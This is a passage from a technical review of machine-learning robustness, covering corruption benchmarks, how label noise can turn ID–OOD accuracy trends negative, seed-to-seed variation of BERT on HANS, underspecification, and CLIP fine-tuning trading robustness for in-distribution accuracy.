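Miller and colleagues noticed that many corruptions give a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and left the reason open. The difference between fog and noise still seems to be present on ImageNet-C, though. Calculated from the errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich list for seven early networks, the R² between clean-image and corrupted-image error is 0.97 for fog and 0.82 for Gaussian noise. These values use plain percentages and so few networks that they are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 results.

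In the same figures, SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%) but, in relative terms, 7% more under Gaussian noise and 34% more under JPEG compression.

The trends may be tighter because objects in ImageNet photos cover many more pixels, so a network can average out more of the noise, but none of the work described here tests this. The file format also matters. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noisy image also has some compression damage. In one case, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports 57% accuracy on severe Gaussian noise when it was added directly, but only 10% on the compressed files.

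### From artificial corruptions to real photos

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy on corrupted images predicts performance on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested ImageNet models on both natural shifts and artificial changes, including 38 corruptions. After they controlled for in-distribution accuracy, robustness to the artificial changes predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best.

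*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tested methods on real blurry photos and reached the opposite conclusion. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photos, and combining AugMix with DeepAugment, another augmentation method, gave the lowest error.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that both results can be right. Gains should carry over when the real damage looks like the artificial kind, as real blur does, but not when the natural shift is something else, such as unusual objects or viewpoints. They did not test this on real photos.

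Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial and real bad weather directly. Their models label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. All of them learned from the same set of street photos, Cityscapes. The team tested them on artificially corrupted Cityscapes photos and on real photos taken at night and in fog, rain and snow:

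| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude from the overall correlation that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy. The correlation of 0.759 leaves 42% of the variation unexplained. Unlike Taori and colleagues, they also did not control for ID performance, so part of the correlation may only reflect that some models are better in general.

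On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on artificial fog follows ID accuracy very closely, but in the street scenes, scores on artificial fog are a poor predictor of scores on real fog. The tasks and models differ, but these results show that accuracy on a corruption can track ID accuracy closely even when the corruption is unrealistic.

Methods for estimating OOD accuracy without labels have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them with 1,444 trained models on 29 OOD datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions, the main test in earlier studies, but generally failed on natural shifts.

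## Mislabelled training data: fitting noise turns the trend negative

Random noise in test images weakens the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, and wrong labels in the training data (label noise) can make it negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a negative correlation in models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They attribute it to label noise combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. The exact pattern of grass behind a cow is a nuisance feature, whereas grass in general is a spurious feature if most cows in the training photos stand on it.

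### How memorised labels cause errors after a shift

Suppose one photo of a cow is labelled "camel". The core features all indicate a cow, so a model can fit this label only by using details peculiar to that photo. Say there are 300 nuisance features, each +1 or −1 at random, and the model chooses a class by the sign of a weighted sum of features. To change the sum for this photo by 2, the model can give every nuisance feature a weight of size 2/300, with the same sign as the feature has in the photo.

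On a new photo from the same source, the 300 contributions mostly cancel and change the score by about 0.12 (one standard deviation), so ID accuracy barely drops. But if a shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, the contributions add up and lower the score by 0.5.

More data doesn't necessarily help. At a fixed noise rate, doubling the dataset doubles the number of wrong labels to memorise. The model also learns the core features better, so ID accuracy can rise while OOD accuracy falls.

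### The lower bound on OOD error

Sanyal and colleagues prove their bound for a linear classifier with weights *w*. They assume that the core features alone determine the true label and that the shift leaves them unchanged. The shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature, independently, with mean νᵢ and a spread of at most σ. Write *k* for the number of nuisance features with a nonzero weight. The theorem has three conditions, with sums over these *k* features:

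- The nuisance weights are neither tiny nor huge: τ ≤ |*w*ᵢ| ≤ *M*.
- On average, the shift opposes the weights: −Σ*w*ᵢνᵢ / Σ|*w*ᵢ| ≥ γ, with γ above 0.
- No example that the classifier calls positive has a score above *C*, where *C* ≤ *k*τγ.

For each of these examples, the probability that the shift pushes the score to zero or below is then at least

1 − exp(−*k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²))

The shift lowers the score by at least *k*τγ on average, and the bound gets closer to 1 the more this drop exceeds the original score. A corollary relaxes the third condition by applying a similar bound only to the share of examples with small scores.

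Suppose 100 nuisance features have weights of 0.04 or −0.04, and the shift moves each feature by 0.2 on average in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, with σ = 0.2. The score then falls by 0.8 on average. If no score exceeded 0.5 before the shift, at least 99.9% of the positive predictions flip, but this guarantee drops to 54% if the largest score was 0.7.

The theorem covers one classifier at a time, so it doesn't prove that classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse OOD. An invented example shows how that can happen. A core feature with weight 1 differs from its midpoint by 1 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The nuisance features have a standard deviation of 1, and the shift moves each by exactly 0.2 against its weight:

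| Nuisance features used | Size of each weight | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4.0 | 94.1 | 62.3 |
| 225 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 95.7 | 56.8 |

The loss of ID accuracy depends on the sum of the squared weights, because random contributions partly cancel. The further loss from the shift depends mainly on the sum of the absolute weights, because the shift's contributions all go in the same direction. Spreading the memorisation over more features can reduce the sum of squares while increasing the sum of absolute values, as in the last three rows. Without nuisance features, the shift would have nothing to act on, and ID and OOD accuracy would be equal.

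The theorem also doesn't involve label noise, so Sanyal and colleagues try to make that link with a separate proposition. It gives a lower bound on the largest nuisance weight in the linear model that fits all the training labels with the smallest weights. The bound grows with the weight that the nuisance features would need to reproduce the pattern of flipped labels. Sanyal and colleagues argue that this required weight is small when no labels are flipped, but that doesn't follow in their setting. The nuisance features are independent Gaussian variables, so every pattern of flips, including no flips, is equally hard to reproduce. The evidence that noise increases the nuisance weights therefore comes from their simulations.

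### The experiments

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea in a linear simulation and on two image datasets:

| Data | Wrong labels in training | Models | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | none | logistic regressions, varying amounts of data | rising |
| Simulation | 20% | the same | falling |
| Colored MNIST | 0% or 15% | three-layer networks, varying widths | rising |
| Colored MNIST | 20% or 25% | the same | falling |
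| FMoW-CS, all labels fitted | none | pretrained ResNets and DenseNet-121 | rising |
| FMoW-CS, all labels fitted | 50% | the same | falling |
| FMoW-CS, not all labels fitted | 50% | the same | rising, but looser than without noise |
| FMoW without the spurious correlation | 50% | the same | almost none |

The simulated data have one core feature and 299 nuisance features. With more training data, ID accuracy rose whether or not the labels were noisy. OOD accuracy rose with clean labels but fell with noisy ones, as the models used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights.

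However, the OOD test in this simulation is unusually harsh. The team designed the shift to hurt each trained model, moving the nuisance features by about 0.25 against the signs of that model's weights. When they varied the shift's direction, the trend was negative within 45 degrees of the exact opposite of the weights and became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. The paper argues that slight opposition is enough to make the trend negative, but a random direction in 300 dimensions would almost always be close to 90 degrees from the weights.

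In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Colour is a spurious feature that matched the label in 35% of the examples in one part of the training data and 70% in the other, but only 10% in the OOD test. The networks were 16 to 2,048 units wide, and all were trained to fit every training label.

FMoW-CS is a version of the satellite images in which 90% of the training images pair each world region with its own type of site, such as Europe with smokestacks. The team used five types of site and fine-tuned about 400 networks with different architectures, widths, learning rates and weight decay. The OOD test used the usual images from later years. A noise rate of 50% is extreme compared with the 1% of wrongly labelled empty photos in DeepFaune New England.

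On the satellite images, the trend turned negative only with label noise, a spurious correlation and models that fit every wrong label. The spurious feature may play the role of the simulation's shift, which was tailored to each model's weights. A real shift can't be tailored this way, but one change in a spurious feature can hurt every model that relies on it. None of the image experiments removed the nuisance features, which would be hard to do with real photos.

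### Clean or noisy test labels

In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues measured ID accuracy on new examples with correct labels. They also used correct OOD labels for Colored MNIST, but they don't state whether the ID labels were correct for either image dataset.

Random errors in the ID test labels would not by themselves reverse a trend. With two classes and a share η of flipped labels, a model with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of

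η + (1 − 2η)*a*

At 25% noise, true accuracies of 80% and 90% become 65% and 70%. The models keep their order, though the gap between them halves.

Colored MNIST may be an exception, because the team appears to have chosen the colours after corrupting the labels. Colour would then help predict the wrong labels too, and networks that rely on it could score higher on a noisy ID test. In that case, part of the negative trend would come directly from the spurious feature, as on Waterbirds, rather than from memorisation through nuisance features.

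### Label noise and spurious features

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain why noise makes a spurious feature more attractive. Take 1,000 photos in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time. With correct labels, a model that uses the bird has nothing to memorise, while a model that uses the background has to memorise 50 exceptions. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the first has to memorise 250 photos and the second 275. The bird's advantage has fallen from 50 photos to 25. In general it is

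*n*(1 − *b*)(1 − 2η)

where *n* is the number of photos, *b* is the share in which the background matches and η is the noise rate. If the background is also easier to learn, a model that favours small weights will switch to it once this advantage is small enough.

The advantage grows with *n*, so more data should help, and it did in Qiao and Low's simulation despite the noise. This is compatible with Sanyal and colleagues' result because the shifts differ. Qiao and Low tested on the minority groups without moving the nuisance features, so memorisation in those features did less damage. Whether more noisy data helps or hurts therefore depends on what the shift changes.

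Qiao and Low also added 10% label noise to Waterbirds and CelebA. With ERM balanced across groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. These drops don't show whether models with higher ID accuracy did worse. The networks were pretrained and memorised fewer of the wrong labels on Waterbirds than networks did on Colored MNIST, so noise can evidently hurt accuracy even when a model doesn't fit all of it. IRM and a similar method resisted memorisation on Colored MNIST, but had no consistent advantage over ERM on real photos.

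Noise in the pretraining data can also move ID and OOD accuracy in opposite directions. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with up to 30% wrong labels, and on web images with up to 30% mismatched captions, then used linear probing on other datasets. Noise of 5% or 10% raised average ID accuracy, while any amount lowered OOD accuracy. With more noise, both fell. Someone comparing clean with slightly noisy pretraining would therefore see a trade-off, while someone comparing moderate with heavy noise would see the usual positive trend. The ID and OOD averages come from different collections of tasks, so these results support Sanyal and colleagues only indirectly. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024) found the same pattern with a vision transformer.

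### How far the linear account explains deep networks

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) supports part of the mechanism using data with no wrong labels. It trained a model on data where a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. Without nuisance features, the model first learned the spurious feature, then had to learn the core feature to fit the exceptions, and ended up accurate on both the exceptions and the other examples. With nuisance features, it memorised the exceptions and never learned the core feature properly. This is the cleanest test of removing the nuisance features, though it measures one model's accuracy on each group, not a trend across models.

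Deep networks can also pick up nuisance features without memorising anything. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Each unit tends to respond more to one class than the other. When training strengthens a unit's response to that class's core features, it also strengthens the unit's response to the background features in the same images. The network then does well on ID data but fails when the background features change sign. Cleaning the labels wouldn't prevent this. Linear networks don't behave this way in the same setting, so a linear theory misses this source of nuisance weights.

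Memorised noise is not always harmful after a shift. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, studied regression on data that vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. A model can fit noise in the weak directions with little added error as long as the new data are no more spread out in those directions than the training data. If the new data are more spread out there, the excess error in some cases shrinks no faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, compared with 1/*n* for a method that discards the weak directions. In those cases, a hundred times as much training data reduces the excess error by at most a factor of about 10, compared with about 100 for the other method.

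The linear theory describes a plausible way for noise to reverse the trend, but it doesn't predict when this will happen in a deep network. The FMoW-CS results are better evidence for deep networks, though they come from one dataset with very heavy noise.

### Early stopping and regularization

On FMoW-CS, preventing the networks from fitting all the wrong labels restored a positive trend. But that group of models combined early stopping, stronger regularization and narrower networks, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. In the linear simulation, a stronger penalty on the weights raised both ID and OOD accuracy. At every penalty strength, though, models trained on larger noisy datasets had lower OOD accuracy.

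A developer who looks only at ID accuracy may see no reason to stop training early. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) proves that early stopping can beat fitting all the noisy labels on ID data, but finds that widening a ResNet reduces the harm from wrong labels. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that early stopping helped shallow image networks, but large, deep ones reached their best test performance after memorising all the noisy labels. If these ID results hold generally, choosing the stopping point by ID accuracy would mean training large networks until they fit the noisy labels, the state in which Sanyal and colleagues found the negative trend.

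More regularization can also increase reliance on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that in ridge regression the penalty with the lowest ID loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases this reliance. A penalty that suppresses nuisance weights may therefore still leave a model vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

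Another option is to find the wrong labels, but this is difficult when the training data come from several sources. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) points out that standard detection methods can confuse a mislabelled image with a correctly labelled one from an unusual source. Its method uses the source of each image to tell them apart. On VLCS, the paper reports that this method raises ID accuracy from 88.5% with ERM to 95.4%, and OOD accuracy from 84.6% to 89.0%. The four methods in that comparison rank in the same order on both tests, so ID accuracy would have been a good guide for choosing among them.

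## BERT and HANS: identical training, equal test accuracy, different behaviour after the shift

The random seed alone can change a network's OOD accuracy considerably, as it did on the Camelyon17 slides. In the best-known example, which uses BERT for natural language inference, ID accuracy hardly changes from seed to seed.

### The word-overlap shortcut

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), which is called entailment, contradicts it, or does neither. The group DRO experiments used sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a dataset for this task usually called MNLI.

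One MNLI pair has the premise "Finally she turned back to him" and the hypothesis "She turned to him", and the correct answer is entailment. A model can get this right just by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although neither implies the other.

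McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the test set HANS from such pairs. In the MNLI training set, they found 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can classify them correctly with a second shortcut.

MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. If pairs that contradict the shortcut are as common in its held-out set of 9,815 pairs as in the training set, there are only about seven of them, so ID accuracy hardly depends on whether a model uses the shortcut.

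HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong one for the other half. The templates cover three kinds of overlap:

- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis uses words from the premise in a different arrangement, as with the doctor and the lawyer.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
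- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

### One hundred runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run began with the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the new last layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracies in percent:

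| Test pairs | Correct answer | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held out | all three | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | entailment | 93 | 96 | 98 | 1 |
| HANS, subsequence | entailment | 98 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| HANS, constituent | entailment | 96 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | not entailment | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| HANS, subsequence | not entailment | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
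| HANS, constituent | not entailment | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

Most of the variation between runs is in one of the six HANS categories, lexical overlap without entailment. In that category, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, but no run exceeded 4% on passive sentences. All the runs did badly on the subsequence and constituent pairs without entailment.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because larger models do much better on HANS. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. On a sample of 300 HANS pairs, the models with at least 3 billion parameters scored 89–94%. The two with fewer than 1 billion scored 81–99% on lexical overlap, but only 16–21% on the constituent pairs without entailment.

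In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been fine-tuned. The models did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt and much better with even one, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The team found almost no HANS text in its pretraining data, so memorised test pairs are unlikely to explain the results.

Neither study repeated the training with different seeds, so they show that newer models rely less on the shortcut, but not that two runs of the same training would agree. Raising the average accuracy does not necessarily reduce the spread between runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding and countering shortcuts raised BERT's accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs without entailment from 9.5% to 54.3%, but the 54.3% is a mean over three runs with a margin of ±18.9 points.

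### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call an entire training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same expected loss on the training distribution. Nothing in such a procedure ensures that the model it returns will do well after a shift.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the daily transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2. The two pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second.

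If an objective is misspecified, as Teney and colleagues use the term, every run should have the same defect. But a defect shared by every run doesn't necessarily mean that the objective is misspecified. All 100 BERT runs failed on passive sentences, even though a model that understood them would lose no ID accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification in four steps:

1. Train the same model repeatedly, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.
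2. Check that the copies have nearly the same ID performance.
3. Run stress tests on all of them. These can use data from a new source, separate subgroups, or matched inputs that differ in one detail.
4. Check whether the spread is large, whether ID performance predicts it, and whether it exceeds what chance would produce.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between runs. The corruptions are from ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions:

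| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images is more than 20 times the ID spread, but on ObjectNet it is only twice as large. The two networks differ by 12 to 42 points on the OOD tests, much more than runs of the same network differ from each other. This variation between runs would hardly affect a trend line across many architectures, but a 50-point range like BERT's on HANS would.

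The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten runs of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in spread was larger than sampling error would explain (p = 0.007). Ten runs of a model for skin conditions varied unusually widely on one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, one such result is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

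The same pattern appeared in 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Each used a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. Their errors on British participants were similar, and those errors had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their errors on other participants.

### Separate low-loss regions

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked at how the weights of the same 100 BERT models differ. They mixed the weights of two models, A and B, in varying proportions:

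θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. If the loss at any point on the line is higher than the same mixture of the two models' losses, a barrier separates the models. For example, two models with a loss of 0.45 each and a loss of 0.60 halfway between them have a barrier of at least 0.15.

The team compared the five models that did best on lexical-overlap pairs without entailment with the five that did worst. The MNLI loss stayed low along the path between the weights of two models in the same group, but usually rose between a good model and a bad one. The two strategies therefore seem to occupy separate low-loss regions, and averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models from different regions can give a model worse than either.

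Juneja and colleagues then sorted all the models into two clusters using only MNLI losses. Cluster membership predicted HANS accuracy far better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did. A developer could use this method to discover, without any OOD data, that runs differ in strategy, but would need other information to tell which cluster is better.

Neither cluster is better at everything. Models in the larger cluster are less prone to the lexical-overlap shortcut, but they tend to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is a constituent (a complete grammatical unit) of the premise. Most of the models that do well on constituent pairs are in the smaller cluster. The clusters also differ somewhat in in-distribution performance, so their test accuracies are only approximately equal.

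More training may not help a model in the worse region. On a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, models near the boundary between the two regions sometimes moved into the better one, but those deep inside the worse region stayed there.

### Telling real differences from sampling error

A vertical line on a plot can also arise by chance. Even if all runs would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of examples, they would differ on a finite test because each gets different borderline examples right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derived an estimate of the variance that remains after removing this effect:

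true variance = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [observed variance − (1/*n*²) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ)]

Here *n* is the number of test examples and *e*ᵢ is the share of runs that get example *i* wrong. The subtracted term is the variance that would arise if a run's errors on different examples were unrelated. Examples that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to this term.

According to the published figures, a pair of the 100 BERT models gave different labels on an average of 6.9% of the 9,815 MNLI examples, or about 677. The chance that one of two runs is right on example *i* and the other wrong is 2*e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ), so the sum of *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ) in the formula is at most half of 677, or about 339. The standard deviation from sampling is therefore at most about √339 / 9,815, or 0.19 percentage points.

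The range of 100 normally distributed values is about five standard deviations, so a range of 1.2 points on MNLI suggests an observed standard deviation of 0.24 points. The true standard deviation is at least √(0.24² − 0.19²), or about 0.15 points. Much of the small difference in ID accuracy could be chance.

On the 5,000 lexical-overlap pairs without entailment, mean accuracy is 28%, so the sampling variance of the number of correct answers is at most 5,000 × 0.28 × 0.72 = 1,008. The sampling error in accuracy is therefore at most √1,008 / 5,000, or 0.6 points. The observed standard deviation across runs is 12 points, so sampling error can't explain the vertical line.

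This conclusion applies only to new sentences from the same templates. The formula also assumes independent examples, so it would overstate the real differences between seeds on Camelyon17, where each slide provides thousands of patches.

Sampling error also weakens the observed correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. If the standard deviation of ID accuracy is truly 0.15 but is observed as 0.24, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.5. D'Amour and colleagues found that the ID differences between their ImageNet runs were no larger than chance would produce. Their runs had hardly any real ID differences, so the weak correlations they report don't show that such differences would be uninformative.

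A simpler check is to split the test set in half and see whether runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. Jordan did this with 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

With the formula, Jordan estimated these standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Model | Test set | Observed | True |
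|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT-base | MRPC, a paraphrase test | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | – | 0.03 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-Sketch, drawings of the same classes | – | 0.26 |

Real differences between runs were much larger on the drawings than on ImageNet, as underspecification would predict. Jordan doesn't know what causes the increase. On MRPC, the larger BERT was also less stable than the smaller one.

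### Does scale remove the spread?

On standard measures, recent large models differ little between runs. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), repeated training runs on a trillion tokens (word pieces) ended with losses less than 0.1% apart. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports that the scores of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on standard benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.3–0.8 points over three runs.

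Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared copies of the same model trained with different seeds. They found that copies of larger models became more alike again in their predictions late in pretraining, while copies of smaller models did not.

BERT's accuracy was also stable across runs on its standard test, so the relevant evidence comes from tests where the training data does not determine how a model will behave. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition and tested them on longer sums. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that did not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same all-or-nothing pattern on other tasks, where the chance of success rises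 with scale.

Under such a pattern, the spread would grow before it shrank. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 10%. If a share *p* of the runs succeeds, the standard deviation is 80√(*p*(1 − *p*)) points. This is 24 points when one run in ten succeeds, 40 when half do, and 24 when nine in ten do. Once almost every run succeeds on a test, scale would have removed the variation on that test, but some runs could still fail harder tests while others pass. The high HANS scores of recent models are consistent with this account but don't prove it.

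Fine-tuning can still produce large differences:

- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points across five seeds on the most variable language tasks. Runs with equal accuracy also often differed in their individual answers.
- In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness of models fine-tuned with five seeds varied substantially in some cases, though part of this came from random choices in generating the answers.
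- With 40% of the training labels flipped, some Llama-2 runs in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) remained robust and others collapsed, depending on the seed.
- Three runs of one recipe for a small Turkish model, *ufakzeka-1* (2026), scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness. They failed 46, 30 and 59 times on an identity test, so the most helpful run had the most failures.

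Some fine-tuning results are stable across runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found little variation between five repeated runs, although any two shared more than 80% of their training documents. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), however, fine-tuned one model with three seeds and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance.

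Better pretraining does not reliably remove the spread. In the ImageNet experiments, BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on low-contrast ones, perhaps because ResNet-50's accuracy on those was too low to vary much. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with several pretrained copies of BERT, they found that results also depended on the pretraining seed.

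Averaging scores over runs gives a better estimate of how a training method performs, but it doesn't make it easier to predict how the one model a developer ships will behave. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two methods also takes about 23 runs of each when the standard deviation is 12 points, as on HANS. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides a resampling method for such comparisons that accounts for pretraining seeds, fine-tuning seeds and the finite test set together.

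A majority vote across runs depends less on any single seed, but it helps little if most runs share a shortcut. The 100 BERT models averaged 28% accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs without entailment. A majority vote is right only when more than half of the models are right, so its accuracy on those pairs can be at most 56%.

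## CLIP and other pretrained models: fine-tuning that costs robustness

The 100 BERT runs changed the same pretrained weights in different ways. Researchers can also choose how much to change pretrained weights, and this choice can move ID and OOD accuracy in opposite directions. CLIP can classify images before any training on the task, so the effect of fine-tuning it is easy to see. Fine-tuning on the task's own images raises CLIP's ID accuracy but often lowers its accuracy on drawings and other shifted images.

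### Three ways to use a pretrained model

CLIP learns to match images to captions, using one network to turn an image into features and another to do the same for a caption. For zero-shot use, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model picks the class *j* with the largest value of

*g*(*x*) · *h*(*s*ⱼ)

*g*(*x*) is the image's feature vector, and *h*(*s*ⱼ) is the feature vector of the caption for class *j*. The caption features act as the weights of a last layer. Linear probing replaces them with weights learned from labelled images, and full fine-tuning also changes the image network.

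Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, compared the three on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. Two of these are new here: ImageNet-R, which shows paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, a set of photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The accuracies in percent are for CLIP's ViT-L/14 model. ImageNet counts as ID, although the zero-shot model has had no training on it:

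| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Linear probing gains 8.6 points on ImageNet and loses 0.8 on average under the distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning gains only one more point on ImageNet and loses another four under the shifts. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), had already found this pattern for linear probing. It also reports that a last layer trained on only 16 images per class matched the zero-shot model on ImageNet but was less robust.

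### Why zero-shot CLIP lies above the usual trend

Zero-shot CLIP loses less accuracy after a shift than ordinary ImageNet models do, possibly because it wasn't trained on ImageNet and so couldn't learn patterns that hold only there. But the difference could also come from CLIP's training images, its use of captions or its objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

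Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some networks on the images with this text, as CLIP does, and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. The networks trained with text roughly followed the usual ImageNet trend, so captions alone did not make them more robust. They also trained a network without a language model on YFCC, the Flickr collection, and it reached similar accuracy to a network trained as CLIP is. They concluded that CLIP's more diverse training images are the main cause of its robustness. One weakness of the first experiment is that the best caption-trained network reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below the models that developers use.

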